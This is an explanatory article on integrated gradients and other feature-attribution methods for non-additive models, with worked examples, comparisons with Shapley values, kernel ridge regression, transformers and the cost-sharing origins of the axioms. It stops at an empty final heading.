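# Integrated gradients for non-additive models: how the scores are defined, why they are linear in the model's coefficients, and how they are computed

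## What is a feature attribution, and what kinds of model are at issue?

A feature attribution is a number that measures how much one feature of an input contributed to a model's prediction for that input. The model can be any rule that turns a list of measurements into a single number. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2024) gives the example of a clinical model that predicts how long a patient will need to recover from an injury, where a user may want to know which features matter most for the forecast. Integrated gradients is one method of computing attributions. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) designed it for neural networks in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, but it works for any model whose output varies smoothly with its features. Its scores have an unusually simple structure for some older statistical models.

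The model is written h, and the input to explain is x, with features x1, x2 and so on. A feature's contribution only makes sense relative to the model's prediction for a second input, called the baseline and written z. If the model predicts fourteen weeks for a patient, "her age added seven weeks" has to mean seven weeks relative to the baseline prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the baseline by the way people assign blame. When people call something a cause, they imagine the case in which it was absent, and the baseline represents that absence. For a network that recognises objects in photographs, they use an all-black image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other common choices, including the population average, a random draw from the training data and a blurred copy of the image.

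The quantity to divide up is then the gap, h(x) - h(z). Say the model predicts nine weeks for the average patient. The gap for our patient is five weeks, and an attribution method might give +7 to her age and -2 to her fitness. The scores carry a sign, they are in the units of the output, and they concern this one patient only. Here they also add up to the gap, a property that goes by the name of completeness:

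h(x) - h(z) = (score of feature 1) + (score of feature 2) + ...

Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness a sanity check that the accounting is reasonably comprehensive. They think it matters most when people use the model's output as a quantity, such as an insurance premium, and less when only the top label counts. But completeness is a weak requirement, because with two features and a total of five, any two numbers with that sum would satisfy it.

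An attribution divides up what the model computes, so it is also not a causal effect. Whether the patient would really recover sooner if she were fitter is a question about the world. Sarpong and Commey warn that users can answer it from the scores only under assumptions about where the data came from, and that few users state these assumptions and even fewer satisfy them.

### A small model to work with

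The division is easy when h is a weighted sum of the features. The gap is then a sum of one term per feature, and feature i's score is its weight times its change from the baseline, w_i·(x_i - z_i). For example, if h(x) = x1 - x2, the input is (2, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0), then the first feature scores 2, the second scores -3, and the gap is -1. Butler and colleagues call this rule the canonical choice for linear models, and say the task for more complicated models is to generalise it in a way that still agrees with the linear case.

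Now add one more term:

h(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3·x1·x2², with w = (1, -1, 0.5)

At the same input, x = (2, 3), the three terms are 2, -3 and 0.5 · 2 · 9 = 9, so h(x) = 8. At the baseline z = (0, 0), every term is zero, so h(z) = 0 and the gap is 8. The 2 goes to the first feature and the -3 to the second. The 9 comes from a product of the two features and would be zero if either feature were zero, so it has to be split between them. Attribution for non-additive models has to deal with terms like this one.

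The natural tool to reach for is the partial derivative. The partial derivative of h in feature i is the rate at which the output changes when feature i moves a very little and all the other features stay where they are. In a linear model it is simply the weight w_i, the same at every input, which is why Sundararajan and colleagues regard derivatives as the natural counterpart of the coefficients in models that have no single weight per feature. In the small model the two partial derivatives are

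- for x1: w1 + w3·x2², which is 1 at the baseline and 5.5 at the input;
- for x2: w2 + 2·w3·x1·x2, which is -1 at the baseline and 5 at the input.

So the slope in the second feature changes sign between (0, 0) and (2, 3), and the result depends heavily on where we measure it. Multiplying the slopes at the input by the distances moved gives 2 · 5.5 = 11 and 3 · 5 = 15, a total of 26 against a gap of 8. The slopes at the baseline, multiplied by the same distances, give 2 and -3, a total of -1. Integrated gradients averages each slope along the straight line between the two points.

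### Two meanings of "linear"

The small model is not linear in the sense used in the last few paragraphs, because its graph is not a flat plane. Statisticians would still call it a linear model, and both usages are correct.

A model is linear in its features if each feature appears only multiplied by a constant, with perhaps a fixed constant added. It is linear in its coefficients if the same is true of the coefficients, the adjustable numbers set during fitting. "Linear regression" uses the second sense. Weisstein, in *Linear Regression*, defines it as regression that is linear in the unknown parameters, and includes polynomial fitting as an example. Denker (2012), in *Single- and Multi-Variable Linear Least Squares*, adds Fourier series, which are built from sines and cosines and so are not linear in the features.

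There is a mechanical test. Differentiate the model with respect to each coefficient; if no derivative contains a coefficient, the model is linear in its coefficients. For the small model the three derivatives are x1, x2 and x1·x2², and no w appears in any of them. SAS's *Linear and Nonlinear Models*, a page of documentation for statistical software, has an example that fails: β + x/α. Its derivative in α is -x/α², which contains α. The example is instructive because the graph of β + x/α against x is a perfectly straight line. The two meanings come apart in both directions, and a plot of the output against a feature does not settle which kind of model one has. (A modeller could rescue this one by fitting γ = 1/α instead, so the property belongs to the way one writes the model down as well as to the curve.)

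A third property is additivity. An additive model is a constant plus a sum of functions of one feature each, and those functions can be nonlinear. Models that are linear in their features are therefore a special case of additive models.

| Model | Linear in the features | Additive | Linear in the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1·x1 + w2·x2 | yes | yes | yes |
| w1·x1 + w2·x2² | no | yes | yes |
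| w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3·x1·x2² | no | no | yes |
| β + x/α | yes | yes | no |

The models at issue are those like the third row. They are hard to explain feature by feature, because they are not additive, and still simple in their coefficients. All of them have the form

h(x) = α_1·b_1(x) + α_2·b_2(x) + ... + α_m·b_m(x)

where b_1 to b_m are basis functions that the modeller settles before fitting begins, and the coefficients α_j are all that the data determine. In the small model the basis functions are x1, x2 and x1·x2², and the coefficients are the w's. A polynomial has powers and products of the features as its basis functions.

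A spline is a curve made of polynomial pieces that join smoothly at chosen points called knots. A cubic spline in one feature also fits the form, because it is a weighted sum of 1, x, x², x³ and, for each knot κ, a function that is zero up to κ and (x - κ)³ beyond it. This is true only if the knots are fixed. If the procedure also adjusts the knots to fit the data, each κ becomes another adjustable number inside a cube, and the model fails the derivative test. Most neural networks fail it for a similar reason, since the weights of one layer multiply the outputs of another.

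The usual way to find the coefficients is least squares, which chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and observed values, as described in *Process Modeling*, a chapter of NIST's statistics handbook. For a model that is linear in its coefficients, the solution has a closed form, so a computer can find it by solving one system of linear equations, without searching.

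### Kernel ridge regression

Even a polynomial with product terms raises the problem of how to split each product between its features, but the form of the problem discussed here arose with a more flexible kind of model. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2023) worked out which statements about feature importance hold across all models that fit a data set about equally well, for additive models, random forests and kernel ridge regression.

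Kernel ridge regression predicts by resemblance. It keeps a list of R reference points r_1, ..., r_R, ordinarily the inputs of the training examples, and compares each new input with all of them. The comparison is the job of the kernel, a function k(x, r) that measures how similar two inputs are. The model is a weighted sum of the similarities:

h(x) = α_1·k(x, r_1) + α_2·k(x, r_2) + ... + α_R·k(x, r_R)

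This is the general form with b_j(x) = k(x, r_j). The reference points do not change during fitting, so each similarity is a fixed function of x, even if it is highly nonlinear.

Two kernels are common. The Gaussian kernel is exp(-‖x - r‖²/(2σ²)), where ‖x - r‖ is the ordinary distance between the two inputs and σ is a width that the modeller chooses. It equals 1 when x and r coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The polynomial kernel is (1 + x·r)^p, where x·r is the sum of the feature-by-feature products of the two inputs and p is a whole number.

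With as many coefficients as training examples, plain least squares could fit every data point exactly, including the noise. The "ridge" in the name refers to a penalty that discourages this. *Make the most of what you have* (2025), a treatment of fast matrix algorithms, presents the method as ordinary least squares plus λ times a measure of the fitted function's roughness, so a larger λ gives a smoother fit that follows the data less closely. The penalised problem ranges over an infinite-dimensional space of functions, but the representer theorem makes it tractable. As *KTBoost* (2019) summarises it, the best function in that space is always a weighted sum of kernels centred on the data points, so only the R weights remain to be found.

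To find them, collect the similarities between the reference points in an R-by-R table K, whose entry (i, j) is k(r_i, r_j), and the observed outputs in a list y. The model's predictions at the reference points are then Kα, and its roughness is αᵀKα. The fit minimises the mean squared error plus the penalty,

(1/R)·‖y - Kα‖² + λ·αᵀKα,

and setting the derivative in α to zero leaves a system of linear equations with the solution

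α = (K + λRI)⁻¹ y,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. *Partial Order in Chaos* uses this version, and so do Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*. *KTBoost* has λ where they have λR, only because it adds up the squared errors without dividing by their number.

In an invented example with two reference points, each point has similarity 1 to itself and 0.5 to the other, the observed outputs are 0 and 8, and λ = 0.25, so λR = 0.5. The matrix K + λRI then has 1.5 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it, and the solution is α = (-2, 6). The fitted model predicts -2 + 0.5 · 6 = 1 at the first point and 0.5 · (-2) + 6 = 5 at the second. Both predictions differ from the observed outputs by design, because a positive λ keeps the coefficients smaller than an exact fit requires. As λ shrinks to zero,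 the coefficients approach about (-5.3, 10.7) and the predictions approach 0 and 8.

The same fitted function also arises in Gaussian process regression, which treats the unknown function as random and works out its probable shape from the data. Kanagawa and colleagues recount a 1970 result that the average prediction of Gaussian process regression is identical to the kernel ridge fit when λ equals the noise variance divided by the number of data points. Butler and colleagues worked out integrated gradients for Gaussian processes, so their formulas for the average prediction apply unchanged to kernel ridge regression.

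Kernel ridge regression is not additive in general. With two features, the Gaussian kernel is a bell curve in x1 times another in x2, and a weighted sum of such products generally can't be written as a function of x1 plus a function of x2. The polynomial kernel is additive for p = 1 but generally not for higher p. For p = 3, expanding (1 + r1·x1 + r2·x2)³, where r1 and r2 are the two features of a single reference point, gives terms that include 3·r1·r2²·x1·x2². This is the same product that makes the small model non-additive, with a different coefficient.

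Laberge and colleagues could read each feature's contribution directly from the fitted function of their additive models, which they built from splines, but they could not do this for kernel ridge regression. *Partial Order in Chaos* acknowledges that no universal rule exists for scoring the features of such a model, and uses integrated gradients with a single baseline.

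## Why is there no single correct score per feature when a model is not additive?

Completeness requires only that the scores add up to the gap, so infinitely many sets of scores satisfy it at every input, even when the model is not additive. For the small model's gap of 8, the scores could be 5 and 3, or 100 and -92. With d features, d - 1 of the scores can be chosen freely, and the gap then determines the last. It is therefore misleading to explain the lack of a universal rule by saying, as people sometimes do, that additive scores do not exist for non-additive models.

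A non-additive model h(x) cannot be written, at every input, as a constant plus a sum of functions that each depend on one feature. If the small model could be written this way, the contribution of feature 1 would depend only on x1, and we could read it off. Because it can't, any set of scores that adds up to the gap at every input must include at least one feature's score that depends on the value of another feature. For example, integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 0) gives feature 1 a score of 2 at the input (2, 0), 5 at (2, 3) and 14 at (2, 6), although x1 is 2 each time.

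### A test for additivity

There is a simple test for whether the one-feature functions exist. Take two features i and j, hold all the others fixed, and compute the mixed difference:

h(x_i, x_j) - h(z_i, x_j) - h(x_i, z_j) + h(z_i, z_j)

The first two terms give the effect of moving feature i from z_i to x_i when feature j is at its input value. The last two subtract the effect of the same move when feature j is at its baseline value. In the small model, moving x1 from 0 to 2 raises the output from -3 to 8 when x2 is 3, but only from 0 to 2 when x2 is 0. The two effects are 11 and 2, so the mixed difference is 9.

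For an additive model the mixed difference is always zero, because each one-feature term is added once and subtracted once. A single non-zero mixed difference therefore proves that h is not a sum of one-feature functions. The small model's mixed difference is 9, so it is not additive.

The converse also holds. Suppose the mixed difference is zero for all pairs of features and all values. With two features, rearranging gives

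h(x1, x2) = h(x1, z2) + h(z1, x2) - h(z1, z2).

The baseline z does not change, so the right-hand side is a function of x1, plus a function of x2, plus a constant, and h is additive. With more features, move from z to x one feature at a time and add up the changes in the output. Zero mixed differences mean that the change from moving feature k is the same whatever values the other features have. Each change is then a function of x_k alone, and again h is a sum of one-feature functions. (This assumes that the model has an output for every combination of feature values.)

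The mixed difference must be zero for all values, because it can be zero for one input and baseline even when the features interact. In the small model it is w3·(x1 - z1)·(x2² - z2²), which is zero at the input (2, 3) if the baseline value of x2 is -3, although the features still interact.

### Additive models leave little to argue about

If h is a constant plus h_1(x1) + h_2(x2) + ..., the obvious score for feature i is h_i(x_i) - h_i(z_i). In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) consider a model that depends on only one feature. They require completeness and what they call sensitivity, which means that a feature with no influence on the output anywhere scores zero. All the other features then score zero, so the active one must score the whole difference h(x) - h(z). If we also require linearity, so that the scores of a sum of models are the sums of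 their scores, the result extends to every additive model. Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity in their own framework because they think completeness and sensitivity are too restrictive.

Many users compare the input with a sample of background inputs instead of a single baseline, and average the scores over the sample. Averaging integrated gradients in this way gives expected gradients. One can do the same with the Shapley value, which is a feature's average effect on the output when features switch from their baseline values to their input values in random order. For an additive model and a background of N inputs, *Partial Order in Chaos* gives the equation

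Shapley value of feature j = expected gradient of feature j = h_j(x_j) - (1/N)·[h_j(x_j^(1)) + ... + h_j(x_j^(N))],

where x_j^(1) to x_j^(N) are the values of feature j in the background sample. Say that h_2(x2) = x2², the input has x2 = 3, and the sample contains the values 0 and 2. Both methods then give 9 - (0 + 4)/2 = 7. *Partial Order in Chaos* concludes that additive models are the only ones for which the notion of feature attribution is unambiguous.

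That is true of the methods in the equation, but the equation doesn't cover some popular methods. One of these multiplies the slope at the input by the input's distance from the baseline. For the function x2² at x2 = 3, with a baseline of zero, this gives 6 · 3 = 18, but the output changes by only 9. The score is wrong as a share of that change, even though the model is additive, because the function is curved.

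Correlated features can also make methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two ways of computing the output when some features are "absent". One can replace the absent features with reference values or average over the values they usually take given the features that are present. In general, the two agree only if the features are independent. Suppose the model is h(x) = x1, and in the data x2 always equals x1, with an average of zero. At the input (2, 2), we would expect an output of 2 from knowing x2 alone. The Shapley value computed by conditioning therefore gives each feature a score of 1, although the model ignores x2. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) attributes disagreement between methods mainly to how they handle interactions and dependencies between features. Interactions cause disagreement even when every method sets absent features to the same reference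 values.

### Every method is a rule for dividing interactions

We can separate the part of a model that the methods agree on from the part that they do not. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, do this by writing the model as a sum of pieces, one for each subset of the features. In the version that uses a single baseline, the pieces are as follows:

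- the constant is h(z);
- the main effect of feature i is the change in the output when feature i alone moves from its baseline value to its input value;
- the interaction of features i and j is the change when both move, minus their two main effects, which is exactly the mixed difference;
- the interaction of three or more features is whatever remains after subtracting all the smaller pieces.

For the small model, the constant is 0, the main effects are 2 and -3, and the interaction is 9. These add up to the prediction, 8. An additive model has no interactions in this decomposition. For other models, the size of the interaction depends on the baseline. If we moved the baseline to (0, 2), the same prediction would split into a constant of -2, main effects of 6 and -1, and an interaction of 5.

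By the argument for additive models, a method that satisfies completeness, sensitivity and linearity must give each main effect entirely to its own feature. Such methods can differ only in how they divide the interactions among the features. The differences are clearest for the product x1·x2² without its coefficient of 0.5. This product equals 18 at (2, 3), and both its main effects are zero.

One method starts from the input, resets one feature to its baseline value, and records how far the output falls. Resetting either feature makes the product zero, so each feature gets 18 and the total is 36. The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over both orders in which the features could move from the baseline to the input. The output changes only when the second feature moves, and that feature gets the full 18, so the average is 9 each. Integrated gradients gives 6 to the first feature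 and 12 to the second, in proportion to their exponents. A method that reports only main effects gives zero to both.

| Rule | Scores for x1·x2² alone | Scores for the small model | Total (gap is 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects only | 0 and 0 | 2 and -3 | -1 |
| Reset one feature at a time | 18 and 18 | 11 and 6 | 17 |
| Shapley value | 9 and 9 | 6.5 and 1.5 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients | 6 and 12 | 5 and 3 | 8 |

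In the small model, the second feature's score ranges from -3 to 6, depending on the rule. All four rows use the same function, input and baseline, and none contains a calculation error.

Laberge and colleagues state three of these rules for any number of features. Partial dependence, a method that plots the average output as one feature varies, keeps the main effects and drops the interactions. The Shapley value divides each interaction evenly among the features that take part in it. Permutation importance, which replaces a feature's values with noise, gives every participant the whole interaction. (With a single baseline, their version of it amounts to resetting one feature at a time.)

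Integrated gradients has no such simple description, because its split depends on the shape of the interaction as well as its size. For example, x1·x2² and 3·x1·x2 both equal 18 at (2, 3), and both are zero whenever either feature is zero. The other three rules give the two functions identical scores, because they use only the outputs at the four combinations of input and baseline values. Integrated gradients splits 3·x1·x2 into 9 and 9, but x1·x2² into 6 and 12.

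One can argue for the uneven split because x1·x2² responds more strongly to a given percentage change in x2 than in x1, and a score that ignores this discards information about the model. One can also argue for an even split because both features were equally necessary for the 18 and neither would have produced any of it alone. Nothing in the function favours either argument. Sarpong and Commey say that asking which of two differing explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Some narrower questions do have a definite answer, such as how far the output would fall if x1 went back to zero. It would fall by 11, and neither the Shapley value of 6.5 nor the integrated gradients score of 5 measures that drop.

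Scores from different methods can differ less as a model gets closer to linear. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that, for smooth models, any complete, sensitive and linear method gives each feature a score equal to the model's slope for that feature at a chosen point, times the feature's distance from the baseline, plus a remainder that comes from the model's curvature. Under a further continuity condition, they bound the remainder, and the bound is zero for a model with no curvature.

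### Evidence from fitted models

A two-feature polynomial can't show whether interactions drive disagreement in the models people fit in practice, so Laberge and colleagues tested this by trying to remove the interactions. They reasoned that a model can be complicated overall and still be nearly additive in parts of the input space. One of their toy models outputs x0 when x1 is at least zero, and x2 otherwise. Over the whole input space, partial dependence, Shapley values and permutation importance give very different importances for x1. On either side of x1 = 0, the model is linear in a single feature, and once they split the data close to that point, the three methods agreed closely.

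Their procedure finds such regions automatically by growing a decision tree, which divides the data by a series of yes-or-no questions about single features. It picks each question to make the model as additive as possible within the resulting regions. One of their measures of non-additivity is the average squared error from approximating the model with only its constant and main effects. The scores for an input use only background data from that input's region.

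The experiments used six public data sets, on subjects such as incomes, credit defaults, bike rentals and California house prices. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which both combine the outputs of many decision trees, were trained on each data set with five random seeds, giving 60 models. Nine region-finding trees were then fitted to each model, 540 in all.

Splitting the data into small regions can reduce disagreement simply by making the scores smaller, because predictions vary less within a small region. Even randomly grown trees consistently reduced the disagreement. Laberge and colleagues therefore compared their trees, which target interactions, with random trees and with ordinary regression trees fitted to the model's output, which shrink the scores directly. The ordinary trees produced the smallest scores, but the trees that targeted interactions reduced disagreement more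 than either alternative, and the differences were statistically significant. This is fairly good evidence that interactions contribute to the disagreement and that smaller scores don't fully explain the reduction.

In a random forest that predicts hourly bike rentals, permutation importance ranked "working day" second among the features, Shapley values ranked it fourth, and partial dependence gave it no importance. Every tree fitted to the bike models split first on working day. In the credit data, a late payment in August raised the model's output, on average, for clients who had paid on time in September and lowered it for those who had not. A single score for the August delay over the whole data set would average these opposite effects. For a simulated robot arm with eight joint angles, however, clear disagreements remained even after a split into eight regions.

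The study did not include integrated gradients, which could hardly have been applied to its models because tree ensembles are step functions with a slope of zero almost everywhere. In a later paper, *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, Laberge and Ahmad list integrated gradients among the methods in dispute and prove that disagreements come from interactions between groups of features. If the groups do not interact, a single explanation remains. Putting interacting features in the same group removes the ambiguity but loses some detail. In the small model, both features would form one group with a score of 8, which only restates the gap.

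### Transformers

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, are non-additive. Their features are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An additive model of a text would give each token a weight, possibly depending on its position, and add up the weights.

The proof uses texts that repeat a single token. A transformer combines tokens through a step called attention, which takes a weighted average of one vector per token, with weights that sum to 1. If the tokens are identical, so are the vectors, and their average is the same however many there are. The transformer therefore gives the same output for "perfect" as for "perfect perfect perfect", whereas an additive model adds the word's weight each time it appears. The only additive models the proof doesn't rule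 out are constant ones and those that depend on the first token alone. The same argument works for transformers with more than one layer.

The proof depends on two conditions. First, it leaves out positional embeddings, the numbers that real transformers add to each token's vector to mark its place in the text. With them, repeated tokens no longer have identical vectors. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size still could not learn to undo the averaging, and they tested this on unmodified models. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on generated texts with a ten-word vocabulary, an average length of 15 words and labels that followed a linear rule. When they then repeated the word "perfect" a varying number of times, the models' outputs were almost constant, whereas simple two-layer networks learned the linear rule well.

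Second, the proof compares texts of different lengths. If all texts have the same length, an average is a sum divided by a constant, so the obstacle disappears. Integrated gradients normally compares an input with a baseline of equal length, so the theorem does not directly apply to it.

Leemann and colleagues conclude that one score per token cannot accurately predict the output after tokens are removed. The small model has the same problem, since removing a feature with a score of 5 lowers the output by 11. Their alternative gives each token two numbers, one for its own effect and one for its weight relative to other tokens. After up to ten random tokens were removed, it predicted the output with up to 70% less error than the closest competing method.

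Single scores did better on a less demanding test, a benchmark that deletes tokens from film reviews according to their scores. Ordinary Shapley values averaged 0.032 across the three models (lower is better), matching the best version of the two-number method, while integrated gradients averaged 0.502. Shapley values also give each token a single score, so non-additivity alone can't explain the poor result for integrated gradients.

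### Reporting the interactions separately

One could also leave the interactions undivided and list them next to the main effects. The explanation for the small model would then be 2 for the first feature, -3 for the second, and 9 for the two together. The Shapley-Taylor index, which Laberge and colleagues used to find interacting features for their trees, lists interactions between pairs of features separately in this way. It divides any larger interaction evenly among the pairs inside it.

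The counterpart for integrated gradients is Integrated Hessians, a method by Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee. It applies integrated gradients twice. The score of the first feature in the small model is itself a function of both features, x1 + x1·x2²/6, which equals 5 at (2, 3). Applying integrated gradients to this function gives 3 to the first feature and 2 to the second. The score of the second feature, 3, splits into 2 for the first feature and 1 for the second. The result is a table of four numbers that add up to the gap:

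| | from feature 1 | from feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of feature 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Score of feature 2 | 2 | 1 |

The two off-diagonal entries are the reported interaction. They sum to 4, but the mixed difference is 9. The other 5 is included in the diagonal entries, which are 3 and 1 instead of the main effects 2 and -3. The table detects interactions, since the off-diagonal entries would all be zero for an additive model, but how much of the output counts as interaction again depends on the rule.

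The number of terms is the larger practical problem. A table of pairs has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries for d features, which is 55 for ten features, 210 for twenty, and about 1.26 billion for the pixels of a 224 by 224 image. Pairs are also not enough in general, because three or more features can interact in ways that no sum of pairs reproduces. The full decomposition has 2^d pieces, which is over a million for twenty features. Kernel ridge regression with a Gaussian kernel generally has all of them, since each of its similarities is a product of one factor per feature.

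## How does integrated gradients divide the gap with a single baseline?

Integrated gradients moves all the features from their baseline values to their input values at the same time, and adds up how much each one changes the output along the way. The route is the straight line from z to x. A point on it is

γ(t) = z + t·(x - z),

where t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the small model, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3), the point at t = 0.5 is (1, 1.5).

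Write g(t) = h(γ(t)) for the model's output at that point. As t increases, feature i moves at the constant speed x_i - z_i, and the output responds to it at a rate equal to the partial derivative in feature i, written ∂_i h. By the chain rule, the output's total rate of change is the sum of these effects:

g'(t) = (x_1 - z_1)·∂_1 h(γ(t)) + (x_2 - z_2)·∂_2 h(γ(t)) + ...

Now integrate both sides from t = 0 to t = 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes g(1) - g(0), which is h(x) - h(z), the gap. On the right, each distance x_i - z_i is a constant and comes out of its integral. The gap is therefore a sum with one term per feature, and integrated gradients takes the i-th term as the score of feature i:

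IG_i = (x_i - z_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂_i h(z + t·(x - z)) dt

An integral over an interval of length 1 is an average, so a feature's score is its change from the baseline to the input times the model's average slope with respect to that feature along the path. The scores satisfy completeness because they are the terms of a sum that equals the gap. A feature with the same value in the input and the baseline scores zero, however strongly the model depends on it.

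### The small model in numbers

At time t the point on the line is (2t, 3t). Substituting it into the two partial derivatives of the small model gives

- for x1: 1 + 0.5·(3t)² = 1 + 4.5t²;
- for x2: -1 + 2·0.5·(2t)·(3t) = -1 + 6t².

| t | Point | Slope in x1 | Slope in x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | -1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | (1, 1.5) | 2.125 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 1 | (2, 3) | 5.5 | 5 | 8 |

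The average of t² between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the average slopes are 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 and -1 + 2 = 1. Multiplying by the distances 2 and 3 gives scores of 5 and 3, which sum to the gap of 8.

The second feature's score of 3 is the sum of -3 from its own term, -x2, and 6 from its share of the product. Along the path, raising x2 lowers the output until about t = 0.41 and raises it after that, which a single score can't show.

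### Products are divided in proportion to the exponents

The split of x1·x2² into 6 and 12 follows a general rule. Take a monomial, a product of powers

h(x) = x1^m1 · x2^m2 · ... · xd^md,

with a zero baseline, and let M = m1 + m2 + ... + md be the sum of the exponents. Then

IG_i = (m_i / M) · h(x).

The proof starts by differentiating the monomial h in x_i, which brings down the exponent m_i and removes one factor of x_i. Multiplying by x_i restores that factor, so x_i·∂_i h(x) = m_i·h(x). At the point t·x, the derivative has M - 1 factors left, each multiplied by t, so x_i·∂_i h(t·x) = m_i·t^(M-1)·h(x). The integral of t^(M-1) from 0 to 1 is 1/M, so the score of x_i is (m_i/M)·h(x).

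In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) give an extreme example, a product in which one feature has the exponent 100 and the other 1. If both features move 2 units from the baseline, the product is 2^101. Integrated gradients gives 100/101 of it to the first feature, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the even split naive, given the structure of the function.

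For a baseline other than zero, the rule applies to products of powers of the differences x_i - z_i. Any polynomial can be rewritten as a sum of such products, so its scores can be computed without calculus by expanding it around the baseline, splitting each term among its features in proportion to their exponents, and adding up each feature's shares. Changing the baseline changes the expansion and therefore the scores.

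### Why the slope at the input is not enough

In the small model, the slopes at the input gave a total of 26 for a gap of 8. They can also miss a contribution completely. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the one-feature function

f(x) = 1 - ReLU(1 - x),

where ReLU(u), a common building block of neural networks, is the larger of u and 0. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. Take 0 as the baseline and 2 as the input. The output has risen by 1, and the only feature must be responsible, but the slope at the input is zero, so a score based on it is zero as well. Integrated gradients passes over the rising part on the way. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5, and the score is 2 · 0.5 = 1.

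Functions that level off are common. A classifier's output, for example, has to flatten as it approaches certainty. Sundararajan and colleagues report that, as a result, gradients at the input highlight irrelevant parts of images.

### The formula comes from cost sharing

Economists had this formula more than forty years before anyone applied it to neural networks. Suppose several departments of a company share a telephone system, and the company has to divide the cost F(x) among them, where x lists their demands. It can charge each department a price per unit equal to the average marginal cost of that department's calls as all demands grow from zero in fixed proportion. Each department's bill is then its demand times the average slope of F with respect to that demand along a straight line from zero, which is integrated gradients with a zero baseline.

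The theory behind this solution comes from Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's book *Values of Non-Atomic Games* (1974), which studies games with so many players that no single one matters. Billera, Heath and Raanan turned the theory into a pricing mechanism, according to *Potential, consistency, and cost allocation prices* (2004). The telephone example comes from their 1978 paper on internal billing rates. The mechanism became known as Aumann–Shapley pricing. In *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004), Friedman later proved that every additive cost-sharing method can be written as a sum of methods that each follow a path from zero demand to actual demand.

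Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, moved from sharing costs to explaining changes in a function's value, with applications to pay-per-click advertising and investment portfolios. They found that a small set of axioms leaves only one possible attribution method when the function is the sum of an additive function and a multilinear one (one in which no feature has an exponent above 1 in any term). Their uniqueness result fails for functions that aren't sums of this kind.

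The monomial rule shows why the class matters. When every exponent is 1, as in x1·x2, integrated gradients divides the product evenly, as the Shapley value does. The small model is just outside the class because it contains x1·x2², which the two methods divide differently. Six years later, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan applied the Aumann–Shapley formula to neural networks and called it integrated gradients.

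### Other paths give other scores

The derivation would have worked for any smooth curve from the baseline to the input. If γ(t) is such a curve and γ_i'(t) is the speed of feature i along it, the score of feature i is

∫₀¹ ∂_i h(γ(t)) · γ_i'(t) dt,

and these scores also sum to the gap. The attribution methods of this form are called path methods. They can give very different scores for the small model:

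| Path from (0, 0) to (2, 3) | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 moves first, then x2 | 2 | 6 |
| Both move together in a straight line | 5 | 3 |
| x2 moves first, then x1 | 11 | -3 |

Averaging the first and last rows gives 6.5 and 1.5, the Shapley values. In general, a feature's Shapley value is the average of its scores over all paths that move one feature at a time.

Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, represent the scores for the function x1·x2 as areas of the unit square, divided by a curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The first feature's score is the area below the curve, and the second feature's score is the area above it. The scores add up to 1 for every curve, but only some curves give the two features equal scores.

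### The axioms

Since the path affects the scores so much, supporters of the straight line have tried to derive it from general requirements, or axioms. Completeness is one. The other axioms in this debate are:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must have a non-zero score. The slope at the input violates this for the levelling-off function above.
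- Dummy: this is the property that Taimeskhanov and Garreau call sensitivity. In the small model, an unused feature x3 would score zero.
- Implementation invariance: two models that always give the same outputs get the same scores, so it makes no difference whether a program computes x1·x2² or (x1·x2)·x2.
- Linearity: the scores of 2f + 3g are twice the scores of f plus three times the scores of g.
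- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores. For x1·x2 at (3, 3) with a zero baseline, each must get 4.5.
- Affine scale invariance: a change of units leaves the scores alone, for example when a temperature is converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius and the model is adjusted to match.
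- Non-decreasing positivity: if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input, no score is negative. The product x1·x2² at (2, 3) with a zero baseline is such a case.
- Proportionality: if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the feature values. For (x1 + x2)³ at (1, 3), the output of 64 must split into 16 and 48.
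- Symmetric monotonicity: if one feature's slope is nowhere greater than another's between the baseline and the input, its score per unit of movement is no greater either, even when the two features belong to different models. A feature that doesn't move scores zero. In x1 + 2·x2, for instance, the score per unit of x1 may not exceed that of x2.

Integrated gradients satisfies all of them wherever its integrals exist and completeness holds. The Shapley value satisfies most of them but not proportionality, since it splits the 64 into 19 and 45.

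### The 2017 uniqueness claim and its counterexamples

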